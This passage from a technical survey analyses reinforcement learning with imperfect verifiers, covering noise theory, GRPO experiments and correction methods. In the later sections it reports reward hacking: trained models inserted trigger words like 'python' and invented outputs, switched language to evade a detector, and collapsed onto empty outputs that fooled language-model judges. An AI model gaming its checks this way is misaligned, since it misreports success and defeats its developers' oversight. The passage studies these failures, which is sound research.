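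When J_Y = 0, verdicts carry no information about correctness, and the best policy is π_ref. When J_Y is negative, the verifier accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones, so training makes the model worse, and lowering β makes it worse still. The verdicts are still informative, because a developer who knew that J_Y was negative could reverse every verdict and obtain a verifier with index −J_Y.

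Over-optimisation does not occur at the exact optimum when J_Y is positive, because average verifier reward is then an increasing linear function of true reward. A policy therefore can't raise one without raising the other.

### Noise inside an exponential

The formula assumes that training averages the verdicts. Policy-gradient methods do this by adding up many updates, each proportional to a reward. The supervised method of Shu and colleagues instead fine-tunes on answers weighted by exp(r̃/β)/Z. If each answer gets a single random verdict, this method averages exp(r̃/β) rather than taking the exponential of the average verdict, as the Boltzmann policy requires.

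Write E for exp(1/β). Before division by Z, a passing answer has weight E and a failing one has weight 1, so the average weight is 1 + TPR·(E − 1) for correct answers and 1 + FPR·(E − 1) for wrong ones. Training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the ratio of the two:

[1 + TPR·(E − 1)] / [1 + FPR·(E − 1)].

For a verifier with positive J_Y, this ratio never exceeds TPR/FPR at any temperature. With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, the limit is 4. At β = 0.2 the ratio is 3.9, which raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.10 to 0.30, whereas the formula gives 0.69. At zero temperature the probability would still reach only 0.31, the share of correct answers among those that pass one check.

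False positives now do much more harm than false negatives. For example, two verifiers can both have J_Y = 0.6. One never accepts a wrong answer but rejects 40% of correct ones, and training on its exponentiated verdicts gives a 0.91 probability of a correct answer. The other accepts every correct answer and 40% of wrong ones, and training on its exponentiated verdicts gives 0.22. The first verifier passes fewer answers, but a pass is good evidence of correctness, whereas a pass from the second is weak evidence and exponentiating the verdict doesn't strengthen it.

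Checking each answer several times and averaging the verdicts before exponentiating fixes most of the problem. With rates of 0.8 and 0.2, two checks per answer give 0.51, five give 0.66 and ten give 0.68. Five rounds at β = 1 with fresh verdicts in each round also give 0.66. Repeated checks don't help if the verifier returns the same verdict on an answer every time.

### The prediction for GRPO without a KL penalty

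*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes GRPO without a KL penalty, where there is no temperature for J_Y to change. GRPO divides centered rewards by σ̃, the standard deviation of the group's verdicts, so in a large group the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J_Y/σ̃.

Let p be the probability of a correct answer to a prompt. In the simplest model, a single logit decides between correct and wrong. The gradient moves it at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)·J_Y/σ̃, and each unit of change in the logit moves p by p(1 − p). Together these give

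dp/dt = η·(J_Y/σ̃)·p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J_Y is positive, so J_Y alone decides the direction. If it is positive, p rises to 1 from any starting point above 0. If it is zero, p has no tendency to move, and if it is negative, p falls to 0. Rad and colleagues summarise the positive case as "rate, not fate", since noise changes how fast the policy improves but not where it ends. They show that the direction also depends only on J_Y when there are many kinds of correct and wrong answers.

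The training speed relative to that with a perfect verifier is J_Y·σ/σ̃, where σ = √(p(1 − p)) is the standard deviation of the true reward. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as long at J_Y = 0.5. The delay is longer when σ̃ is larger than σ. For example, if both error rates are 0.25 (so J_Y = 0.5) and the model solves a prompt 12.8% of the time, the initial speed is 0.36 of the noise-free speed.

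The prediction describes how p moves on average. With a finite group of G answers, p also fluctuates by an amount that shrinks only in proportion to 1/√G. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, in which a trait spreads or disappears by chance. Noise in the verdicts weakens the average movement but does not reduce the fluctuations in proportion. If the verifier flips 40% of verdicts and the model is right half the time, estimating the direction of improvement takes 25 times as many answers as it would with an error-free verifier. A run with small groups and a weak signal can therefore go wrong even when J_Y is positive.

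With a KL penalty, the endpoint of training again depends on the verifier's errors. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, p then settles between its value under π_ref and 1. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that GRPO with a KL penalty still improves on π_ref when J_Y is positive, but that its final accuracy is strictly lower than with a perfect verifier.

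### Code experiments and the two kinds of error

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with groups of eight answers and no KL penalty. They checked whether each program was correct with a full test suite, then flipped the verdict at random with chosen probabilities. Each run lasted two passes over the data, or 1,410 steps. Each result is an average over five runs, measured on 594 validation problems. The untrained model solved 12.8% of those problems.

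| J_Y | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The sign of J_Y predicts the direction in every row. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the runs do not show whether the endpoints agree, because accuracy was still below the noise-free level when training stopped. The collapse in the last row is faster than such a small negative index would suggest. One possible cause is that the failing model wrote longer answers. Answers cut off at the length limit got a reward of zero, which would have added false negatives and pushed J_Y lower.

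The two rows with J_Y = 0.3 differ by 1.3 points, or about eight validation problems, and false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this with their formulas for late training, where the share of wrong answers falls like 1/t² if there are no false negatives and like 1/t otherwise. But by those formulas, the verifier with false positives should have done better.

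The factor J_Y/σ̃ early in training fits the result better. On a prompt that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the verifier with false negatives passes about 4% of answers, all of them correct. The verifier with false positives passes 74% of answers, of which only 17% are correct. The standard deviation of the verdicts is 0.44 with false positives and 0.19 with false negatives, so p initially rises 2.3 times more slowly with false positives.

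The same formula predicts the reverse for easy prompts. Swapping the two error rates leaves σ̃ unchanged when p is one half. False positives slow learning more when p is below one half, and false negatives do when it is above. This may explain why *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found the opposite, with false negatives lowering accuracy faster than false positives. It trained models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models of similar size in the experiments of El Mansouri and colleagues solved more than 65% of GSM8K after noise-free training, so p is probably above one half for many of its prompts.

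*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* also tested whether sampling more answers per prompt makes up for noise. The accuracy gap persisted, and the benefit of additional samples fell off sharply. This is evidence against reading "rate, not fate" to mean that extra computation can make up for noise in practice, although taking more samples per step is not the same as training for more steps.

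### Experiments that seem to disagree

Damage in other experiments ranged from almost none to severe. At the mild end, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on the 374 training problems of MBPP. The reward was the share of three unit tests that a program passed. Each time a prompt came up, the researchers decided at random, with a chosen probability, whether to flip every test result for its group of 16 answers.

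| Share of groups flipped | J_Y | Average score late in training | Difference from no noise, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |

The untrained model scored 0.487, so even with 40% of groups flipped, training produced most of the possible gain. Part of that gain may have come from formatting, because answers without a code block received a penalty of −0.25 that the noise never altered. The validation set was also small, at 90 problems, and the intervals reflect only variation between training runs. In a smaller test on graduate-level science questions, single runs with no noise, 5% noise and 30% noise all peaked at about 0.60, up from 0.54 before training.

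Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result by Lv and colleagues (2025), who trained with PPO and flipped the rewards for whole questions. With rewards flipped on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, while it reached 75.85% without noise. At 50% it learned nothing, as the theory predicts when J_Y = 0. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J_Y is 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning.

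El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses. They flipped verdicts at random, independently for each answer, and trained mostly with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Noise lowered final accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points. The table compares the designs.

| Experiment | What each flip covers | Training | Score without noise | Score with noise |
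|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B, code | One answer | GRPO, clipping, no KL penalty, 2 passes | 20.8% | 18.6% at J_Y = 0.7 |
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B, code | A group of 16 answers | GRPO, clipping, no KL penalty, about 33 passes | 0.890 | 0.884 at J_Y = 0.6 |
| Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | A question | PPO | 75.9% | 72.0% at J_Y = 0.2 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | One answer | Dr. GRPO, no clipping, KL weight 0.01, 10 passes | 65.7% | 59.8% at J_Y = 0.7, 35.0% at J_Y = 0.1 |
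| El Mansouri and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, mathematics | One answer | Dr. GRPO, no clipping, KL weight 0.01, 10 passes | 52.2% | 24.9% at J_Y = 0.3 |

The length of training explains part of the disagreement. If noise mainly slows learning, it lowers final accuracy more in a run that stops early. The run on 374 problems went through its small training set about 33 times, and its accuracy had largely levelled off, so a slower run had time to catch up. Rad and colleagues stopped after two passes, while accuracy was still improving.

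Even at equal J_Y, the loss of signal depends on whether errors flip whole groups or individual verdicts. Flipping a whole group reverses the sign of all its advantages without changing their sizes. If this happens with probability s, the average advantage is 1 − 2s times the original, so flipping 10% of groups preserves 80% of the signal. Flipping individual verdicts also increases their standard deviation, which GRPO divides by. For a prompt that the model solves one time in eight, flipping 10% of individual verdicts leaves about 66% of the signal in large groups.

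Individual flips do further harm when every answer in a group is wrong. Without noise, GRPO makes no update from such a group, and it still makes none if the verifier flips every verdict in the group. If the verifier instead flips each verdict independently with probability 10%, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 16 wrong answers passes. If exactly one passes, its advantage is +3.9, and training reinforces a wrong answer chosen at random.

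Plesner and colleagues compared flips of whole groups with flips of whole answers, both at a 10% rate. For Qwen3 8B, the best score was 0.891 with flips of whole groups, 0.864 with flips of whole answers and 0.900 without noise. For GLM4 9B, the best scores were 0.900, 0.866 and 0.905, in the same order. Several of these settings had only one or two runs.

The KL penalty is a less convincing explanation for the large losses. With a KL weight of 0.01 and J_Y = 0.1, the effective temperature is 0.1. The Boltzmann policy at that temperature would solve a prompt 96% of the time even if π_ref solved it once in a thousand attempts. A fall from 65.7% to 35.0% therefore can't come mainly from a lower optimum, unless the penalty acted very differently than in the formula. Slow or unstable training is a more likely cause.

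El Mansouri and colleagues left clipping out of their main experiments, which may account for some of the instability. Clipping limits how much a single update can gain by changing an answer's probability. They restored it in a 50-step test with Llama-3.2-1B, using a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2. Accuracy was 51.3% without clipping and 57.0% with PPO's usual limits. The test included no noise-free runs, so clipping may have improved training in general.

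Differences between models remain hard to explain. Qwen models may tolerate verifier errors unusually well, since Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) found that they can improve at mathematics even when the rewards are incorrect. Yet in the experiments of El Mansouri and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 points at J_Y = 0.3, while Qwen3-4B lost 27.4. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, random errors mostly delayed learning in the arithmetic experiments of *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), but an OLMo model ended lower when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers.

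### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows both error rates can remove the bias from the average verdict. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this the backward correction. It replaces each verdict with

r̂ = (r̃ − FPR)/J_Y.

With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, the corrected reward is 1.33 for a pass and −0.33 for a fail. A correct answer averages 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0. The Boltzmann policy for the corrected reward is therefore the same as for the true reward, and the probability in the example returns to 0.94. Individual rewards vary more, because the correction multiplies the spread of the verdicts by 1/J_Y, which is 10 when J_Y is 0.1.

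The forward correction of Cai and colleagues needs only the false negative rate. It reweights the terms of the policy gradient so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with the true reward. Subtracting TPR from each verdict has this effect. A correct answer then averages 0 and a wrong one −J_Y, so only wrong answers change the policy on average. Cai and colleagues report that both corrections improved mathematics training with noisy verifiers, and that the forward version was more stable under heavy noise. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average policy gradient unchanged, so the improvement must come from less variable updates or other details of training.

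GRPO's own normalisation cancels the backward correction. Subtracting FPR has no effect once GRPO subtracts the group mean, and dividing by J_Y has no effect once it divides by the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the divisor with an estimate of the standard deviation that the true reward would have. They take the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part due to noise:

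Z_v = Var(r̂) − [r̄·TPR·(1 − TPR) + (1 − r̄)·FPR·(1 − FPR)]/J_Y²,

where r̄ is the mean corrected reward. In the example, π_ref is correct one time in ten and the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.534. Noise contributes 0.444, which leaves 0.09, the variance of the true reward. With the groups of five answers used in the experiments, this estimate varies a great deal and can be negative, so the method sets a small positive minimum.

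The error rates have to come from labelled examples. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training problems, spoiled half of the correct solutions by changing numbers or adding bugs, and counted the verifier's mistakes. With 747 correct and 747 wrong solutions, their theorem bounds the error in J_Y at 23.5% for one of the reward models, with 95% confidence. Overestimating J_Y by that much would give a probability of 0.86 in the example instead of 0.94.

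| Model and training method | Reward model | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO | AceMath-7B-RM | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Dr. GRPO | AceMath-7B-RM | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.5% | 79.1% |

These results are on GSM8K. On programming problems, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points. With artificial noise, the correction sometimes helped much more. It raised Llama-3.2-1B from 53.0% to 68.5% when the false positive rate was 0.2 and the false negative rate was 0.3. The model reached only 65.7% without noise, and El Mansouri and colleagues attribute the difference to a possible regularising effect.

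The theory gives little reason to expect gains of this size. When all prompts share one pair of error rates, the correction in Dr. GRPO multiplies every advantage by the same constant, 1/J_Y. The optimiser, AdamW, rescales gradients by their recent size, which cancels most of this change. The main remaining effect is a weaker KL penalty, which was already small.

One comparison also suggests that separate runs varied by several points. In GRPO, correcting the rewards without changing the divisor leaves every advantage the same, apart from the effect of a tiny stabilising constant. But El Mansouri and colleagues, using Llama3.1-8B-ORM, measured 72.8% with this partial correction and 76.5% with no correction. They took the drop as evidence that the variance adjustment is necessary. Since the two procedures are almost identical mathematically, the 3.7-point difference is more likely to be chance,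 and most of the gains in the table are no larger.

The theoretical case for correction is stronger when error rates differ between prompts. An uncorrected run that doesn't divide by the standard deviation then learns fastest on the prompts with the highest J_Y, and dividing by each prompt's own J_Y removes this imbalance. El Mansouri and colleagues leave prompt-specific error rates to future work.

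The backward correction doesn't rescue exponentiated weights, because exponentiating r̂ still can't raise the odds by more than TPR/FPR. An unbiased weight has to correct the exponential itself:

weight = 1 + (exp(1/β) − 1)·(r̃ − FPR)/J_Y.

At β = 0.2 with rates of 0.8 and 0.2, the weight is about 198 for a pass and −48 for a fail. These weights are correct on average, but ordinary supervised training can't safely use negative weights, so repeated checks are the simpler remedy.

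All of these corrections assume that the measured rates still hold later in training. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose probability of rejecting a wrong answer fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model producing the answers became stronger. If its TPR stayed at 0.9, J_Y would fall from 0.58 to 0.07, and a correction using the original rates would leave the effective temperature about eight times too high. A pair of rates also cannot describe a persistently wrong answer key or an error that the policy learns to trigger, because the chance of a mistake then depends on the prompt or the answer's content.

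## Pass/fail verifiers with systematic errors

A systematic error recurs whenever an answer has a certain property, so it doesn't average out as random flips do. For example, a verifier may reject every solution that ends in 12/36. The sign of Youden's index still shows whether the exact optimum is more accurate than the reference policy, but the index no longer shows how accurate that optimum can become.

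### The accepted answers set the limit

Suppose the verifier gives every answer a fixed verdict of 1 or 0, and let a be the probability that an answer from π_ref passes. The Boltzmann formula multiplies the weight of each passing answer by exp(1/β) and leaves the others alone, so π̃ passes with probability

μ = a·exp(1/β) / (1 − a + a·exp(1/β)).

All passing answers gain by the same factor, so they keep their proportions under π_ref, and so do the failing ones. This gives

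accuracy of π̃ = μ·(share correct among passing answers) + (1 − μ)·(share correct among failing answers).

Both shares are properties of π_ref and don't depend on the temperature. The share of passing answers that are correct is the verifier's precision on reference answers. As β falls, μ approaches 1 and accuracy approaches that precision. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that the whole policy converges to π_ref restricted to the accepted answers. Of all the policies that always pass, this one is closest to π_ref, at a KL divergence of log(1/a).

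For example, suppose π_ref's answers to a prompt divide up like this:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Wrong | 0.03 | 0.67 |

The reference policy is correct 30% of the time, and 90% of its passing answers are correct. Accuracy under π̃ is 0.50 at β = 1 and 0.89 at β = 0.2, and never exceeds 0.90. If the verifier's errors were random but occurred at the same rates, accuracy would be 0.97 at β = 0.2 and would approach 1 as β fell. With fixed verdicts, accepted wrong answers get the same reward as accepted correct ones, so changing β cannot make the correct ones more likely relative to the wrong ones.

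On a harder prompt, π_ref might be correct only 1% of the time, with each answer having a probability of 0.009 of being correct and accepted, 0.001 of being correct and rejected, and again 0.03 of being wrong and accepted. The limit is then 0.009/0.039, or 0.23. Youden's index is slightly higher than before (0.87 against 0.86), but most accepted answers are now wrong because π_ref gives so few correct ones.

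False negatives alone don't lower the limit, because a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer has a precision of 1 however many correct answers it rejects. But the rejections reduce a, the share of π_ref's answers that pass, so reaching a given pass rate after training requires a lower temperature β. By Dymetman's formula, a pass rate of 90% requires β = 0.45 if half of π_ref's answers pass and β = 0.23 if a tenth do.

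### Error rates of deployed verifiers

According to the survey by Gupta and Joshi, rule-based mathematics checkers have a precision of at least 0.99, so they hardly limit accuracy. However, they withhold reward from some correct answers. On average, they recognise 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct.

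The next table lists the accuracy limits implied by three pairs of measured error rates from the survey, assuming that every error is systematic and that the rates hold for π_ref's answers to the prompt.

| Verifier | False positive rate | False negative rate | Limit if π_ref is correct half the time | Limit if π_ref is correct one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 1 | 1 |
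| Language model as judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, artificially corrupted solutions | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.97 | 0.77 |

AceMath-7B-RM rejects more than twice as many correct answers as the judge, but its limits are much higher.

Test suites usually err by accepting incorrect programs. Running 80 times as many tests on the HumanEval programming problems lowered measured pass rates by up to 19.3% to 28.9%. Tests written by language models can instead reject correct programs. In one set of model-written tests for repaired tasks, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference solution. Reference solutions can also be wrong, as 11% of HumanEval's are.

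### An arithmetic checker with injected errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Kazuki Egashira and colleagues added chosen errors to an otherwise perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. A generator supplied new problems at every step, so the researchers could measure true reward throughout training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, mostly with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

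They describe four outcomes. In ideal training, the verifier makes essentially no errors. In delayed training, true reward lags behind but ends up at a similar level. In a plateau, true reward rises and then stalls at too low a level, and in a collapse it eventually falls. The table gives the share of new problems that each model solved on the first attempt.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
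|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects a common way of formatting equations | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

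The false negatives had the effect expected from the precision limit. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed training. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to add repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

Each model did more than insert the accepted word, or trigger, into its usual answers. With "Certainly", the model opened with that word and then mostly reasoned correctly, while with "python" it wrote code it could not run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by the trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage a perfect verifier would give to the starting model's answers that contain the trigger. It is positive if answers with the trigger are correct more often than other answers to the same prompts.

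They then repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases, each of which appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's initial answers. Four of the runs show the range of outcomes.

| Accepted phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
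| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau. Phrases with a negative one led to a collapse if they were frequent and faded away if they were rare. Predicting the outcome therefore requires the sign of the conditional advantage as well as the frequency. Gupta and Joshi say that the damage follows the product of conditional advantage and frequency. This product separates the two negative cases, at about −0.8 and −1.7 percentage points, but it doesn't rank the four runs by damage, since the largest product in absolute terms, 3.3, comes from a run that plateaued.

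The broad pattern held with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but it depended more on the starting policy. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the error had no effect. For the same model, accepting answers close to the right number led to a collapse, instead of a plateau, at every tolerance except the smallest.

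### Why training can end far below the exact optimum

The exact optimum can't explain the collapse with the "python" verifier. That verifier accepts every correct answer, so its Youden index on π_ref's answers can't be negative, and π̃ is at least as accurate as π_ref on every prompt. Qwen's accuracy should therefore have stayed at 20.6% or above at any temperature, but it fell to 0.6%.

One reason is a missing or weak KL penalty. Without the penalty, a policy that always writes code and invents a number scores as well as one that always adds correctly. The Boltzmann formula selects the policy that keeps π_ref's mix of accepted answers, but the reward alone does not favour that mix. The final policy then depends on which behaviour grows fastest during training.

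Because the ordinary policy gradient favours behaviours that are already common, one accepted behaviour can crowd out the others. Once nearly every answer passes, the advantages vanish, so training no longer restores the behaviours that were crowded out. This may be why "let me verify" faded. OLMo's initial answers were correct about 16% of the time but contained that phrase only 5.9% of the time. "Reason step by", which prevailed, was more than twice as common as "let me verify" at the start.

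Repeating a phrase was also easier to learn than adding correctly. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. Unlike adding correctly, which requires a different answer each time, repeating a phrase is the same behaviour on every prompt, so rewarding it on one prompt raises its probability on the rest.

Shared parameters can cause a collapse even with a KL penalty and a perfect verifier. Dymetman shows this with strings of three symbols from a three-symbol alphabet. A string passes if its first and last symbols match, as 9 of the 27 do. The model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it can't copy the first symbol to the end unless the middle one matches too. At β = 0.2, the trained model gives 97% of its probability to the three strings that repeat a single symbol. At β = 0.1, it gives 97% to one string. The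 exact limit would give the six other passing strings about 49%.

The objective itself produces this result. For two policies π and π′,

J̃(π′) − J̃(π) = (difference in pass rate) − β·(difference in KL from π_ref).

As β falls, any advantage in pass rate eventually outweighs the KL term. A model can easily memorise one passing answer, but it may be unable to represent π_ref's full mix of passing answers without also producing some that fail. If the memorised answer is wrong but the verifier accepts it, accuracy on that prompt is zero, regardless of the verifier's precision.

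Another experiment by Egashira and colleagues goes against the precision limit more directly. They changed the verifier that accepts nearby numbers so that it accepted nearby numbers on only one side of the right answer. This halved the set of accepted wrong answers, which raised both precision and the exact limit. Training nevertheless ended lower, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided reward taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

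A systematic error does less damage when the checker makes it only some of the time. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" half the time, the models did not learn to exploit the error. At 80%, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. The theory predicts an improvement because correct answers now have a higher average score than exploits. At β = 0.2, the odds of a correct answer over an exploit grow by a factor of exp(2.5), or about 12, when the checker accepts exploits half the time, but don't change when it always accepts them.

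### A test suite with natural false positives

Egashira and colleagues chose the errors they studied, while Zhang studied those in a test suite in actual use, the original MBPP tests. He fixed the main hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. One group of models was trained with rewards from those tests and the other with rewards from a much larger suite for the same problems. Both groups otherwise had the same setup: a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, 250 problems, 400 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty, and five random seeds per group.

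Models trained on the original tests received 8.37 points more training reward. On 292 other problems, where Zhang scored all models with larger test suites, they scored only 0.20 points lower. The upper confidence bound on this gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point limit he had set in advance.

The models also did not learn to exploit the weak tests more as training went on. False positives, meaning rewarded programs that failed the larger suite, made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, close to the 15.3% measured before training. This matches the exact optimum, where passing answers keep their original proportions relative to each other, although these runs had no KL penalty to enforce that. New 800-step runs with two other model families also showed no increase in this share, but for one of them, the Llama model, the statistical test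 would have missed a rise of about four percentage points 63% of the time.

Zhang estimates that 47.57% of the false positives were truly wrong, with a 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5%. The estimates were 45% and 63% with the two other model families. By the first estimate, about 7% of the rewarded programs contained real bugs.

The wrong programs also differed from the exploits in the arithmetic experiments. They were attempts to solve the problem that contained a bug, and each bug was specific to one problem. On the problem that produced the most of them, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. No single behaviour earned a reward on every problem, so there was little for shared parameters to spread from one problem to another. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes.

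The result is good evidence against the claim that any persistent false positive ruins training, but much weaker evidence that leaky tests are safe. The models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and training improved them by only about two points on the held-out problems, so there was little improvement for the errors to reduce. The upper bound of 0.75 points is about a third of that improvement. On the 47 held-out problems with leaky original tests, the Qwen models trained on the larger suite did 1.60 points better, but in one of the other model families, training on the larger suite gave worse results. A stronger model trained for longer might also find a general exploit that these models never produced.

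### Judges that accept empty answers

Language models used as judges make the more dangerous kind of error, because the same output can pass on almost every prompt. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only a short phrase that would normally introduce a solution. According to the survey, 94.26% of its outputs became the same phrase. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted these outputs even though it was given the correct answer.

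The researchers then gave ten such content-free responses, some just a single punctuation mark, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The worst case in the table is the highest rate that any one response reached on any one set.

| Judge | Average false positive rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
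| General-Verifier, trained for this task | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Larger judges were not reliably safer, though the models tested are now old. Among the Qwen models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined low false positive rates with good accuracy on ordinary answers, while those with 32 and 72 billion were easier to fool. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote sometimes raised the false positive rate, from 12.8% to 87.6% for the 7-billion-parameter judge on school mathematics. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt worked much better on mathematics, but in many other cases an answer is hard to grade without the question.

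Such an error would barely affect the exact optimum. If π_ref gives correct, accepted answers 27% of the time and an empty one once in 10,000 attempts, and nothing else passes, the limit on accuracy is 0.9996. The optimum would be less accurate if the judge accepted empty answers more reliably than full solutions. At β = 0.01, an acceptance rate ten percentage points higher multiplies the odds of the empty answer over a full solution by about 22,000. Otherwise the training process must cause the collapse, and an output that the judge accepts on every prompt spreads most easily through shared parameters.

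Chance also affects whether a training run collapses. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on 500 mathematics problems against a language-model judge. According to Gupta and Joshi, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs and within about 170 steps. All ten runs used the same judge, with the same errors. Across these runs and others on school mathematics, 88% of the false positives were empty outputs.

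A stronger policy exploited the same judge less. In three runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues counted 96, 164 and 191 false positives, and 85% of the answers that passed were correct. A model that can solve the problems can also earn the reward by answering correctly. With a different judge, the small model never found the remaining weakness, and its training did not collapse.

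### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key causes a systematic error on a single prompt. The verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts only wrong answers that match the key, so precision is zero. The exact optimum moves toward the wrong answer in the key if π_ref ever gives it. If π_ref never does, every answer it gives fails and the optimum is π_ref itself.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call these two cases active and inactive labels. Inactive labels still lower performance, because the model learns nothing from those prompts. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 44.5 on six mathematics benchmarks when 10% of its 800 training problems were mislabelled this way, and 36.1 when 50% were.

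Because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, correct labels on some prompts can reduce the harm from wrong labels on others. When half the labels were wrong, the model's most common answer at first became more accurate on mislabelled prompts almost as fast as on the others, but accuracy on the two groups later diverged. Yang and colleagues attribute the early rise to skills that the model learned from correctly labelled prompts. Their remedy replaces a label with the model's most common answer if that answer has stayed the same and is becoming more frequent. This raised average benchmark scores by 3.6 to 3.9 points, but it could also reinforce a mistake that the model makes increasingly often.

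Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that at least 16.4% of the "incorrect" labels in an earlier study's dataset were right. In that study, Rulin Shao and colleagues had reported that a model trained only on incorrect labels came within 5% of one trained on correct labels on MATH-500, which suggested that wrong answer keys hardly matter. Zhu and Kang removed the correctly labeled problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769.

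With the wrong labels, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct labels, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on other competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The wrong labels were answers the same model had given before, so it could easily match them and earn reward. The average training reward was 149% higher than with correct labels, so a developer who watched only the reward would have preferred the wrong labels.

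The results with random labels are harder to explain. When Zhu and Kang replaced each answer key with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, the model could rarely match it, so the exact optimum should have stayed close to π_ref. Instead, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's, possibly because GRPO strongly reinforces a lucky guess when no other answer in its group passes.

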